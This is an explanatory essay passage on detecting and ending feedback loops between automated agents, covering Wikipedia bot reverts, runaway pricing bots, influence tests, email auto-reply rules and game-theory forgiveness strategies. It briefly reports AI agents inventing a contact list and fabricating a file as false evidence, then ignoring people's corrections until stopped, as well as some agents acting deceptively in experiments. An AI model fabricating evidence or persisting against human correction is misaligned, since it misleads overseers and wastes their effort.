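Falling novelty works better for conversations, where an agent can measure what share of the phrases in each message are new. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models of similar size answered each other, starting from a variety of sentences. In many of the conversations, both models began producing similar, repetitive text and kept doing so. The experiment cut off every message at 50 tokens, often in mid-sentence, so longer messages might behave differently. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which single models also repeated themselves or reasoned in circles, so falling novelty does not show that the other system is responsible.

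### Wikipedia's bot fights

Wikipedia's editing bots provide the best evidence of how badly such patterns can mislead. Volunteers run them to do repetitive work, such as repairing links. Sometimes one bot undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, which Wikipedia editors call a revert.

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Bots make far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts, so the totals alone don't show that bots are more prone to conflict.

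Tsvetkova and colleagues measured imbalance, which is the difference between the two sides' revert counts divided by their total, and reciprocity, which is how often the next revert comes from the other side. If two bots take turns for ten reverts, the imbalance is 0 and the reciprocity is 1. If one bot makes all ten, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0. Pairs of bots were more balanced and more reciprocal than pairs of people, as we would expect of programs caught in a loop. They typically went a month between reverts. The researchers concluded that bots often got into pointless fights, some lasting years.

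Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis for seven editions up to 2016 and examined what the bots were doing. One supposed fight was between Xqbot and DarknessBot. After an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, an old title led to the article's new location only in two steps, so Xqbot pointed the old title straight to the new one. About seven months later another editor reversed the renaming, and DarknessBot made the same kind of repair, which happened to restore the text that Xqbot had replaced. The two bots ran identical code for this job, and both were reacting to the editors' decisions, not to each other.

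About 96 percent of the reverts between bots on articles either made repairs of this kind or maintained links between language editions. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 percent, and at most 4 percent, were real conflicts.

They also tried combining two warning signs, keeping only reverts that came within 180 days and were between two bots with more than one revert on the same page. By their counts, 30,642 reverts met both conditions, but about 90 percent were routine work. Real conflicts were so rare that even a sensible filter produced mostly false alarms. An agent that meets thousands of harmless systems for every loop will have the same problem.

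The two studies appear to disagree about reciprocity because they counted reverts differently. Geiger and Halfaker counted page by page and found that 94 percent of reverts got no revert in return, while Tsvetkova and colleagues combined all of a pair's reverts. Two link-repairing bots that clean up after editors on hundreds of pages will each undo some of the other's work, but seldom on the same page. An agent should therefore count exchanges about one item, such as one product or one conversation, before it concludes that another system is reacting to it.

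Some bots really did undo each other's work. Mathbot wrote links in a long form every day, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two. They reversed each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT kept restoring. These two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days.

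We find Geiger and Halfaker's account more convincing because they traced individual cases and published samples for others to check. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also noticed that link-maintaining bots made most of the reverts, and expected the problem to have ended in 2013, when a central database took over the links. But Geiger and Halfaker could not find a general way to separate conflict from routine work from records of who edited what and when alone, because they also needed to know what each bot was for.

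### Statistical tests of influence

An agent that has both systems' histories can test whether one helps predict the other. The economist Clive Granger proposed the best-known test in 1969. To find out whether shop A influences shop B, an analyst predicts B's next price first from B's past prices alone, then from the past prices of both shops. If adding A's prices makes the predictions significantly better, A "Granger-causes" B. In a feedback loop, each shop should Granger-cause the other.

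Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to uncertainty. It measures how much A's past reduces the uncertainty about B's next move when B's past is already known. Suppose A's price goes up or down each day with equal probability, and B copies the move a day later. B's past doesn't help predict its next move, but A's last move determines it, so the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, the information in one fair coin toss. This method can detect influence that a standard Granger test would miss, such as a program that responds only to large changes, but it usually needs much more data.

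Both methods measure prediction, so a common cause can look like influence. If shop A passes on changes in the price of copper after one day and shop B after two, A's price changes predict B's perfectly, although B ignores A. If each shop's price follows copper with some random variation of its own, each price history contains extra information about copper and so helps to predict the other, and the test can find influence in both directions. Adding the copper price to both predictions solves this, but the analyst can only add causes they have thought of and can measure.

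An agent can also mistake a shared schedule for a reaction. When an administrator locks a Wikipedia page, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. Geiger and Halfaker found that these removals came most often after 7 or 30 days, the usual lengths of a lock. The first bot's edit predicts the second's, and the delay between them is very regular, but both edits depend on when the administrator locked the page and for how long.

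The tests can also miss an obvious loop. Suppose an agent always charges 27 percent more than its rival, and the rival then matches the agent's price. The rival's price rises 27 percent per cycle, so its last price gives the best prediction of its next one. Adding the agent's price doesn't improve the prediction, because that price is always 1.27 times the rival's. A Granger test would find no influence of the agent on the rival, even though the rival's program responds only to the agent's price.

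### Why observing a loop may not reveal the other system's rule

Control engineers have long faced this problem, because they often have to work out how a machine responds while a controller is running it, a task they call closed-loop identification. The controller's actions depend on the machine's behavior, so the two always change together, and the data may not show which changes the controller caused.

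In the pricing example, the rival might be matching the agent's last price, or it might be raising its own price by 27 percent every cycle regardless of the agent. Both rules produce the same prices as long as the agent follows its own rule. More data would not help the agent tell them apart, and neither would random variation in the rival's prices, because the agent would copy that variation into its own price. If the agent divided the rival's price by its own current price, it would get 0.79 every time, but that is only the inverse of its own markup.

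The agent can tell the two explanations apart by changing its price for a reason that does not depend on the rival. In the table, the rival starts at $100, and the agent skips its third increase.

| Cycle | Agent's price | Rival's next price if it matches the agent | Rival's next price if it rises regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $127.00 | $127.00 | $127.00 |
| 2 | $161.29 | $161.29 | $161.29 |
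| 3 (agent holds) | $161.29 | $161.29 | $204.84 |

A deliberate change of this kind is a probe. The agent may already have the evidence it needs in its old records, because anything that interrupted its usual rule can serve the same purpose, as long as the cause did not also affect the rival. For instance, its software might have been down for a day, its price might have reached a ceiling, or its owner might have changed the markup.

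### Holding still or making small random changes

Now suppose the rival's prices vary randomly by about 2 percent around the price its rule sets. If the agent holds its price at $161.29, a rival that matches it will charge roughly $155 to $168. A rival responding to a common cause that is still pushing prices up will charge about $197 to $213. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent can tell the two cases apart after a single cycle.

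The agent could instead keep raising its price and toss a coin each cycle to decide whether to charge 1 percent more or 1 percent less than its rule says. If the rival copies the agent, the rival's price will be about 2 percent higher after an upward change than after a downward one. The random variation in any one cycle is as large as this difference, so the agent has to average over many cycles.

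To be reasonably sure that the difference isn't due to chance, the agent might require it to be at least three times its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate. Suppose the agent makes random changes of s percent, the rival copies a share r of each change, and the noise is 2 percent. The agent then needs about (3 × 2 / (rs))² cycles. If the changes are 1 percent and the rival copies them fully, that is about 36 cycles.

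| Size of each random change | Cycles needed if the rival copies all of it | Cycles needed if it copies half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 144 |
| 2% | 9 | 36 |
| 5% | 2 | 6 |

At 27 percent growth per cycle, prices would rise more than 5,000-fold in 36 cycles, so tiny random price changes are far too slow to detect a runaway. The agent can detect one quickly by holding its price fixed, because it would otherwise have made a very large change. When prices are steady, holding the price fixed changes nothing, so the agent has to move its price to learn whether its rival is reacting.

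These calculations assume that the rival responds within one cycle, that noise is independent from one cycle to the next, and that the agent already knows how large the noise is. The small numbers in the table depend heavily on the last assumption. The timing of the pause must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the rival. If the agent holds its price because of news that copper is getting cheaper, the rival may stop raising its price for the same reason. A randomly timed pause could still coincide with the end of a copper shortage, but repeating the pause at another random time makes such a coincidence much less likely.

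### What a probe costs

Keeping a price fixed is most expensive when there is no loop. If the price of copper really is rising and a shop sells ten lamps at $20 when it should have charged $25.40, the pause costs it up to $54, or 21 percent of the revenue it could have earned that cycle. Random price changes of 1 percent cost much less per cycle because the gains and losses nearly cancel, but the agent must continue them for longer.

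The downside of pausing also depends on the setting. A bot that pauses in an Ethereum auction can lose the whole prize. A chat agent that waits an hour before replying loses little if it is talking to another bot, but it may annoy a person who needs an answer.

The other system may also treat a probe as a signal. A seller that raises its price to see whether a rival follows is doing the same thing as a repricing tool with a "resetting" strategy, and its customers may end up paying more. Skipping an increase gives the agent the same kind of information without inviting the rival to raise its price.

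### Slow loops and loops with many members

A probe can miss a loop because the agent is observing the wrong party or stops too soon. Suppose shop A charges 10 percent more than B, B charges 10 percent more than C, and C charges 5 percent less than A. The loop gain is about 1.15, so prices rise exponentially, but B never looks at A's price. If all three shops update once a day using the previous day's prices, a pause by A affects C after one day and B after two. If A checks B after only one day, it will wrongly conclude that B's increases are unrelated to A's price. The pause has to last at least as long as a change takes to go all the way around the loop.

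If the agent doesn't know how long the other system takes to react, it can make small random changes and look for the same sequence of ups and downs in the other system's behavior one cycle later, two cycles later and so on. Each extra delay it checks raises the probability of a chance match. With 30 possible delays and a threshold of three standard errors, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8 percent. A threshold of four standard errors reduces this to about 0.2 percent but raises the number of cycles needed from 36 to 64.

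An agent also needs a long enough memory. FrescoBot took a month or two to respond to Mathbot, so a program that kept only a week of records could not have found that loop. A language model agent that starts each task with an empty history has the same problem, unless its software keeps a running count of its exchanges with each system.

Detecting a reaction is even harder in a large group. If a hundred sellers all follow the average price, each seller's price makes up only 1 percent of that average. A rival then copies only a hundredth of any change the agent makes, and the number of cycles the agent needs to detect the reaction using random price changes of 1 percent rises from 36 to 360,000. The agent can't realistically detect the loop by probing, so it has to rely on whoever runs the market.

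### Automatic-reply marks in email

Email programs have dealt with automatic reply loops for decades. If two people both turn on out-of-office replies, their programs may keep replying to each other indefinitely. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard for preventing this, recommends that automatic replies include the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in the header, the technical information at the top of an email. Other programs should not reply automatically to a message with this line.

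Scheduled messages, such as a nightly report, carry the value "auto-generated" instead. Both values show that a program sent the message, but only "auto-replied" shows that the program was responding to another message. This distinction is useful because most bot labels show only that a bot is present.

The mark works only if the sender includes it, so a message without it may still be automatic. Martin (2015) wrote a detector for automatic email, ran it on about 100,000 messages, and found that such mail is not always easy to detect reliably.

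Moore's recommendations include two other safeguards for this reason. An automatic reply can have an empty return address, which leaves other programs nowhere to send an answer. An out-of-office program should keep a record of whom it has answered and wait several days (seven is the suggested default) before sending the same notice to the same address. If one program follows this rule and the other follows none, the first sends a single notice, the second answers it, and the exchange stops for a week, even if the first program hasn't identified the other as automated.

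Language model agents rarely write the same reply twice, so their software would have to count replies to each counterpart regardless of the wording. This count would still miss a loop with a counterpart that keeps changing its address, and Moore warns that return addresses are easy to forge.

Moore also addresses a worse failure called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several more and each of those does the same. Moore recommends that an automatic reply normally go to only one recipient, which keeps the messages from multiplying.

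Mail servers have a separate defense against messages that travel in circles. Each server adds a line to the header when it passes a message on, and a server can reject a message that has collected too many lines, typically 100 or more. This hop count does not stop two out-of-office programs from replying to each other endlessly, because every reply is a new message whose count starts again. A count that carried over from message to reply would work better. Email replies normally list the identifiers of earlier messages in the exchange, so an agent could count how many of its own messages appear there. This count starts over if any party in the loop leaves the list out.

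### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents have no equally established mark, though several proposals exist. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that safety controls depend on. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that individual running copies of an AI system should have their own identifiers, linked to information about the system. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to contact it. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal for web traffic, bots sign their requests cryptographically so that a website can verify who sent them.

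Identifiers would help an agent accurately count its exchanges with a counterpart that uses several accounts, and could let it alert the counterpart's owner. They could also prevent some confusion about who is speaking, although Flux misread messages that carried its own user ID. But an identifier does not show whether its holder is reacting to anyone. For that, the agent still needs other evidence, such as an "auto-replied" mark or the result of a probe.

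Wikipedia's experience suggests that identification will be incomplete even where it is compulsory. Its rules require bots to run from separate accounts, usually with approval. Even so, Tsvetkova and colleagues started with 6,627 suspected bot accounts and confirmed only 1,549. Most of the accounts they checked by hand belonged to people or vandals. Geiger and Halfaker found bots that had never received the official bot label and bots with names such as ArticleGrinder, which a search for "bot" would miss.

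A mark can also be wrong. While Cyberbot II was deleting parts of references, its edit summaries still described the edits as "rescuing" sources, because its developer had written the summaries assuming the program would work correctly. An agent that relied on these descriptions would have concluded that the bot was helping.

### Can language models recognize an automated counterpart?

When there is no mark to check, a language model can try to recognize its counterpart from the conversation. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having each question a partner that was either another copy of the same model or a different model imitating it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77 percent. GPT-5.4 was right only 55 percent of the time, although it was the best at fooling others.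 Mistral Large was right 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Longer conversations helped the better judges. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude's success rate rose from 40 percent with one turn to 90 percent with three or more. The judges mostly asked about identity and style, but in 63 percent of the trials that contained any recognizable test, they also asked about subjects such as mathematics, logic or science. Recognition is probably easier outside the experiment, where most counterparts aren't trying to imitate anyone. All nine models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

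*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the family of the model that had written a text. It reports that models reliably recognize their own family, but this may partly reflect a tendency to guess their own family. On math solutions, OpenAI's models scored 0.37 (on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and wrong guesses) at identifying their own family. Two of the nine models that wrote the texts were OpenAI's, so answering "GPT" every time would have scored about 0.36. Claude models showed more real skill, scoring about 0.4 for both their own family and OpenAI's in a follow-up test. Identifying the exact version was much harder, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got it right in at most 26 percent of cases.

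Models can also lean toward assuming that a counterpart is human. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) tested language models on recorded games in which middle schoolers had tried to spot AI players. The models did better than chance but much worse than people, and many hardly beat always answering "human". An agent with this tendency would let a loop continue because it thinks a person is waiting for an answer.

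In all three studies, the researchers told the models to work out who or what they were dealing with. The results therefore show how well models can recognize a counterpart when asked, but give little idea of how often an agent busy with another task would check. Fable 5 recognized a price war without being asked, but one example doesn't show how common this is.

Knowing that the other system is a copy of the agent would be especially useful, because the agent could then predict the copy's behavior from its own. If it is about to answer a thank-you with another thank-you, the copy probably will too. Models respond to this information in some settings. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated in a game where players contribute to a shared pot.

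*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on open-ended questions, such as naming a city. With no reason to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for two people. The copies had no contact, but their shared training was a common cause of their answers. Matching behavior is therefore weak evidence that two copies are reacting to each other. When copies were rewarded for giving different answers, they still agreed 27 percent of the time, and telling them that the other player was an identical copy lowered this by only about 2 percentage points.

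This similarity can also make a probe misleading. If two copies both hold their prices in the same cycle, each will see that the other has stopped and may conclude that the other was reacting to it, even if rising costs had been driving both prices. Choosing the moment at random avoids this, but a language model is a poor source of randomness. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies still agreed 12 percent of the time. An agent should have its software draw a random number to decide when to probe.

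## What an agent can do to end a loop, and what that costs

An agent that has found a loop can cap its own output, react less strongly or more slowly, pause, stop using the counterpart's output, contact the counterpart, or call a person. Some of these moves only postpone the damage instead of ending the loop. The table applies each move to the $23.7 million book, assuming that bordeebook's program makes it while profnath's keeps charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's price.

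| Move | Effect on the price | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the price | The rise stops at the cap | The price stays there, and the cap may block a justified increase |
| React less strongly | The price settles if the loop gain falls below 1 | The program follows real market changes less closely |
| React more slowly | The price still rises, but more slowly | The program is late to respond to real changes |
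| Pause | The rise stops until the pause ends | The price may be wrong in the meantime |
| Ignore profnath's price | The loop ends | The program loses information about the competition |
| Contact profnath | The loop ends if profnath agrees and keeps its word | Agreeing on prices may be illegal |
| Call a person | The loop ends if the person changes a rule | Somebody has to be available and paying attention |

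### Reacting more slowly or less strongly

Suppose bordeebook's program moves only a tenth of the way toward its target price each day. If bordeebook's price is $100 and profnath's is $99.83, bordeebook's rule gives a target of $126.84, so the program raises the price to $102.68. The price then grows by about 2.7 percent a day instead of 27 percent, and doubles in about 26 days instead of three. Starting from $134.97, it would pass $1,000 after 76 days and reach $23.7 million after about 15 months.

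If prices grow by a factor g per day, moving only a fraction k of the way to each new price changes this factor to 1 + k(g − 1). This is still above 1 whenever g is, however small k is. Even if both programs moved only a tenth of the way, prices would rise by about 1.3 percent a day. The delay gives the owners more time to notice, but it also makes the programs slower to follow real changes in value. If the book's real value jumped by 20 percent, such a program would still be missing almost half of the increase a week later.

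Slowing down fails because the program blends its target with its own last price, which the loop has already inflated. Blending the target with a number from outside the loop works much better. Suppose bordeebook's program blends its usual target with a reference price of $100, taken from past sales.

| Weight on the usual target | Loop gain | Where bordeebook's price settles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | $110 |
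| 50% | 0.63 | $137 |
| 75% | 0.95 | $514 |
| 90% | 1.14 | never settles |

A gain just below 1 prevents a runaway but can still leave the price far too high, so the program needs some margin.

Profnath could have stopped the climb on its own by pricing below 0.787 times bordeebook's price, because 0.787 × 1.270589 is almost exactly 1. That would have meant a discount of more than 21 percent, when 0.17 percent was enough to be the cheapest. Both prices would then have fallen toward zero until one of them reached a floor.

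### When waiting works

Waiting ends some loops, such as a retry storm, where backoff can give the server time to clear its backlog. It doesn't end a loop between two pricing programs, because they have no backlog. If they pause for a week, prices stay where they are, and the next update raises them by 27 percent again.

Waiting also helps when a program acts on old information. The warehouse program with the day-old count could end its cycle by ordering every other day, so the count always includes its last delivery. The cluster manager that Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed also waits, but it does so to prevent failures. Once a failure has started, according to the incident reports they cite, engineers often have to restart the system or cut off communication between its parts.

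An agent can ask whether the problem would shrink if both sides did nothing for a while. If it would, waiting may be enough. Otherwise, somebody has to change a rule or a limit.

A pause can still help if something new happens during it. The 2010 trading halt may have worked because people placed new buy orders, whereas a paused pricing program resumes with the same rule and the same data.

Ignoring the counterpart is more reliable, but it isn't always possible. If bordeebook had no copy of the book, as Eisen suspected, it would have had to buy one from profnath to fill an order, so a program that ignored profnath's price could have sold at a loss. Its safest option would have been to withdraw the listing. A chat agent that mutes its counterpart ends the loop at once, but it may miss a real request later.

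### Contacting the counterpart or calling a person

If two sellers agree to stop undercutting each other, they have formed a cartel. Contacting the other side is much less troubling when the loop benefits nobody. For example, two companies could have their chat agents agree to stop after 20 messages or to take turns using a busy server.

Such agreements need enforcement, as the broken truces between vending machines showed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents in a game where they bargain while finding a route to a goal. One agent often has to help before it gets anything back, so the other has an incentive to take the help and leave. The agents could negotiate contracts, written either in code or in ordinary language that needed interpreting, which the game then enforced. These contracts could improve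 cooperation more than ordinary trading did. Two agents that meet on the open internet may have nobody to enforce a contract, in which case each can judge the other's promise to stop only by its record of keeping promises.

Unlike either program, a person can question the rule itself, but people don't always do so. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably spotted the book's price and corrected it by hand. The correction didn't last because it left both pricing rules in place. An agent that calls for help should therefore report the loop ("my price and this seller's are raising each other by 27 percent a day") as well as the price.

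The person also needs the power to stop the agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a project where AI agents with their own computers and email accounts work together. While four agents were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched over four days, for more than eight hours each. People repeatedly told them there was no list, but the search ended only when a person stepped in to stop it.

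People are also slow and easily overloaded. An agent has time to call a person when a book price rises 27 percent a day, but the two bots competing for Free Coin placed all their bids within 14 seconds. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load and inserting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. An agent can reduce the burden by first capping or pausing its own output and calling a person only if the stakes justify it.

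### Tit-for-tat and the cost of one mistake

Stopping a runaway book price costs a seller nothing, because nobody would have paid millions of dollars for the book. Backing off is harder when an agent has to give something up and the other system may not back off too. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies' programs share a server, and each can hold back or send requests at full speed. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both go at full speed, each gets 1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

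Running at full speed scores more points whatever the other program does, so in a single round both programs do it and each get 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Over repeated rounds, each program can base its next move on the other's last one. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, holds back in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move.

Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the 63 original programs working again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat but can also break out of a run of alternating retaliation.

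A single mistake is enough to start such a run between two tit-for-tat programs.

| Round | First program | Second program | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Full speed, by mistake | Holds back | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | Holds back | Full speed | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | Full speed | Holds back | 5 and 0 |
| 5 | Holds back | Full speed | 0 and 5 |

Both programs follow their rule correctly from round 3 on, but each averages 2.5 points instead of 3. The loop gain is exactly 1 because every hostile move causes one hostile reply. Another mistake may end the hostile moves or leave both programs making one every round.

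Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that even extremely rare mistakes drastically worsen tit-for-tat's results. This happens because tit-for-tat has no way to repair a mistake. If mistaken hostility and mistaken restraint are equally likely, two tit-for-tat programs eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. They then average 2.25 points per round, whether mistakes happen once in a hundred rounds or once in a million.

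### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy, generous tit-for-tat, always answers restraint with restraint but forgives some hostile moves at random. If both programs forgive one hostile move in three, each hostile move brings retaliation with probability 2/3, and the gain over a full round trip falls to 4/9. A mistake then leads to two retaliations on average before both programs return to restraint.

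More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but it would also let a program gain by being hostile. Suppose a program goes at full speed once against a generous opponent that forgives a share q of hostile moves, and then holds back again. In the first round the program gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the opponent retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the program's score by 3 points. The expected loss of 3(1 − q) is greater than the gain of 2 only if q is below one third.

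Constant full speed would be worthwhile only if q were above one half, so the temptation to cheat once sets the limit. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives Molander's general formula, in which the limit is the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Here the point values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same limit by simulation in 1992. They started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, and let the strategies that scored well become more common. At first an almost constantly hostile strategy seemed certain to win. Then the one close to tit-for-tat spread, and much later a generous strategy that forgave about a third of hostile moves replaced everything else. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that the same thing can happen in a simpler version with three strategies.

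The right amount of forgiveness depends on what is at stake. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses a version in which a player who holds back loses c and the other player gains b. A player can then safely forgive up to a fraction 1 − c/b of hostile moves. If a program gives up one unit of speed and saves the other program four, the limit is three quarters. If it saves the other program only 1.25 units, the limit is one fifth.

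Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each repeatedly changing its strategy in the direction that most improved its own score. The learners ended in constant hostility when they all learned at the same rate, but close to the generous limit when their rates varied, because the slow learners were still rewarding cooperation when the others had nearly stopped.

### Accepting retaliation after a mistake

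Contrite tit-for-tat repairs a mistake in another way, by having the program at fault accept the punishment. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe how it tracks each side's standing. A player loses good standing by making a hostile move without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may retaliate against one in bad standing without losing its own good standing.

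If the first program goes at full speed by mistake in round 2, it holds back in round 3 while the second program retaliates. Both are then in good standing, so both hold back in round 4. The retaliation lasts one round, and a deliberately hostile program gains nothing from it.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to mistakes. If the other players have adapted, contrition restores cooperation even faster and without the risk of exploitation.

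But contrition repairs only mistakes in acting, such as a bug that sends too many requests. If one program wrongly believes that the other has been hostile, it retaliates, the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked, and the two are soon fighting again. False alarms are mistakes in perception like this one, and they are common among agents looking for loops. Forgiving at random helps with both kinds of mistake. An agent can combine the two strategies by accepting one round of retaliation when it knows it has made a mistake and forgiving some apparent hostility from others.

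### Can others exploit an agent that backs down?

If other agents know that an agent always backs down, they can refuse to back down themselves. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) contains an extreme example, in which two agents negotiate a meeting time for their owners. In one version, the first agent may not give up its preferred slot or suggest another, and it can apply pressure by filing a permanent review of the other agent's owner that managers can read. Nearly every deal was for the first agent's preferred slot. The rules almost guarantee this, since an agent that can't move can only make a deal on its own terms, so the result is weak evidence of how easily models give in. It does show why an agent that can't yield has an advantage over one that can.

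The table shows how much protection different strategies give in the server game, using long-run averages against an opponent that always goes at full speed. One of them, Pavlov, holds back only if both sides made the same move in the last round.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's points per round | Opponent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 0 | 5 |
| Pavlov | 0.5 | 3 |
| Forgive one hostile move in three | 0.67 | 2.33 |
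| Tit-for-tat, ordinary or contrite | 1 | 1 |

An opponent could get 3 points per round by cooperating with any of these agents, so it gains points by being hostile to an agent that always holds back, does no better or worse against Pavlov, and loses points against the other strategies. An agent with limited forgiveness loses a third of a point per round against an opponent that never cooperates, but recovers quickly with one that does. The agent has to forgive at random, because an opponent that knew which hostile moves would be forgiven could make only those.

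The agent can also make its restraint conditional. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyzes two agents that have made an agreement and can each keep it or exploit the other. An agent that always complies gives the other a reason to exploit it. If it commits to complying only when the other does, the other no longer gains from exploiting it, and both have reason to accept the agreement. For example, an agent sharing a server might cut its requests by 10 percent, then restore them if the other side hasn't made a similar cut within an hour. Starting with a small cut limits what it can lose. But this is tit-for-tat again, so a missed or misread reply can undo the agreement unless the agent also forgives occasionally.

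Verification would let an agent check its counterpart's intentions before backing off. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on programs that can read or simulate each other. Simulation can lead agents to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by making new kinds of threats possible. In experiments where language model agents could read each other's programs, some cooperated and others were deceptive. Reading an agent's code would reveal little if its decisions come from a language model.

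Reid and colleagues suggest keeping records of each agent's past conduct. This requires lasting identities, so that an agent can't escape a bad record by starting a new account. Even then, an agent may behave well for a long time and cheat when the most is at stake.

Exploitation is a concern mainly when agents compete for something, such as a prize or server time. An agent that leaves an empty conversation gives the other agent nothing of value.

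### When both sides back off together

Two agents that back off correctly can still create a new loop. Suppose a server is getting 100 requests a minute more than it can handle, and two agents each respond by cutting 100. The server now has room for another 100, so both add 100 back, and the overload returns. The cycle continues as long as each agent tries to correct the whole problem by itself.

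If each agent corrects only half of the gap, their two cuts of 50 add up to the right amount. If only one of them is reacting, the gap still halves each time, from 100 to 50 to 25. Moving part of the way works here because the agents are overcorrecting, but it failed for the booksellers because their rules kept pushing prices further in the same direction. With four agents, cuts of 50 each would remove twice as much as necessary, so an agent in a larger group has to make smaller corrections.

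Agents that stop completely have a similar problem if they all return at the same moment. Two agents that each choose at random between two return times have a 1/2 chance of colliding. If they double the number of possible times after each collision, the chance of three collisions in a row is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or one in 64.

It is useful for both agents to return to restraint at the same time. After a mistake, two Pavlov players both go at full speed for one round. Because they made the same move, both hold back in the next round, which ends the feud. But Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov is not robust, and it gives as much as cooperation would to an opponent that never holds back.

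Two agents can also each wait for the other to act. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both stop replying to avoid a loop, nobody may place the order. Before an agent stops replying, it should record what is unfinished and who should finish it, preferably where its owner will look.

### Should the agent or the platform set the limits?

Much of this would be unnecessary if marketplaces and other platforms prevented loops. Platforms can observe all the participants, so they can detect a loop more easily. Amazon, for example, had both booksellers' prices and could have calculated the loop gain more easily than either seller. Any limit a platform sets also applies to every participant, including agents that can't recognize a loop or won't stop.

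Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource, because agents that hold back soon lose out to those that take more. They cite GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models share resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have made it last. People have preserved real fisheries and pastures through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. These measures all need somebody with authority over the users. A platform can also change the rules so that agents no longer gain from the loop, as search engines did when they moved to second-price auctions.

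The best argument for relying on the agent is that many loops form between systems that no single platform controls. Amazon and Target could match each other's prices though neither ran the other's store. The open internet has no operator either, so Reid and colleagues advise organizations to assume that any counterpart there may be hostile.

The agent may also know better than the platform what its owner wants. A platform's message limit applies equally to a long negotiation and an empty exchange. Platforms raise false alarms too, as the booksellers whose listings were disabled found, and an agent can often respond more gently by slowing down or asking its owner.

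Whether the agent's owner or the platform should set the limit depends on whether holding back puts the agent at a disadvantage. When a loop mostly hurts the agent's own owner, as with an absurd book price or a nine-day conversation, the owner has good reason to build in a limit without waiting for a platform. This limit should be in software that the agent can't override, because agents have described loops correctly without stopping them. When restraint helps everyone but disadvantages any agent that holds back, as with a shared server or fishery, the platform has to enforce a common rule. Agents can still hold back more than the rule requires, but the platform can't rely on voluntary restraint in place of a rule.

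## Training and testing de-escalation in simulation

A programmer can write a rule such as generous tit-for-tat directly into a bidding program, but a language model agent needs instructions or training to show restraint. Simulation is useful for this training because a runaway price there costs nobody any money. There is fairly good evidence that agents can learn to avoid mutual harm in simple games, but much less that they would behave the same way with real counterparts or that this training helps them recognize a loop.

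### Why ordinary training makes agents greedy

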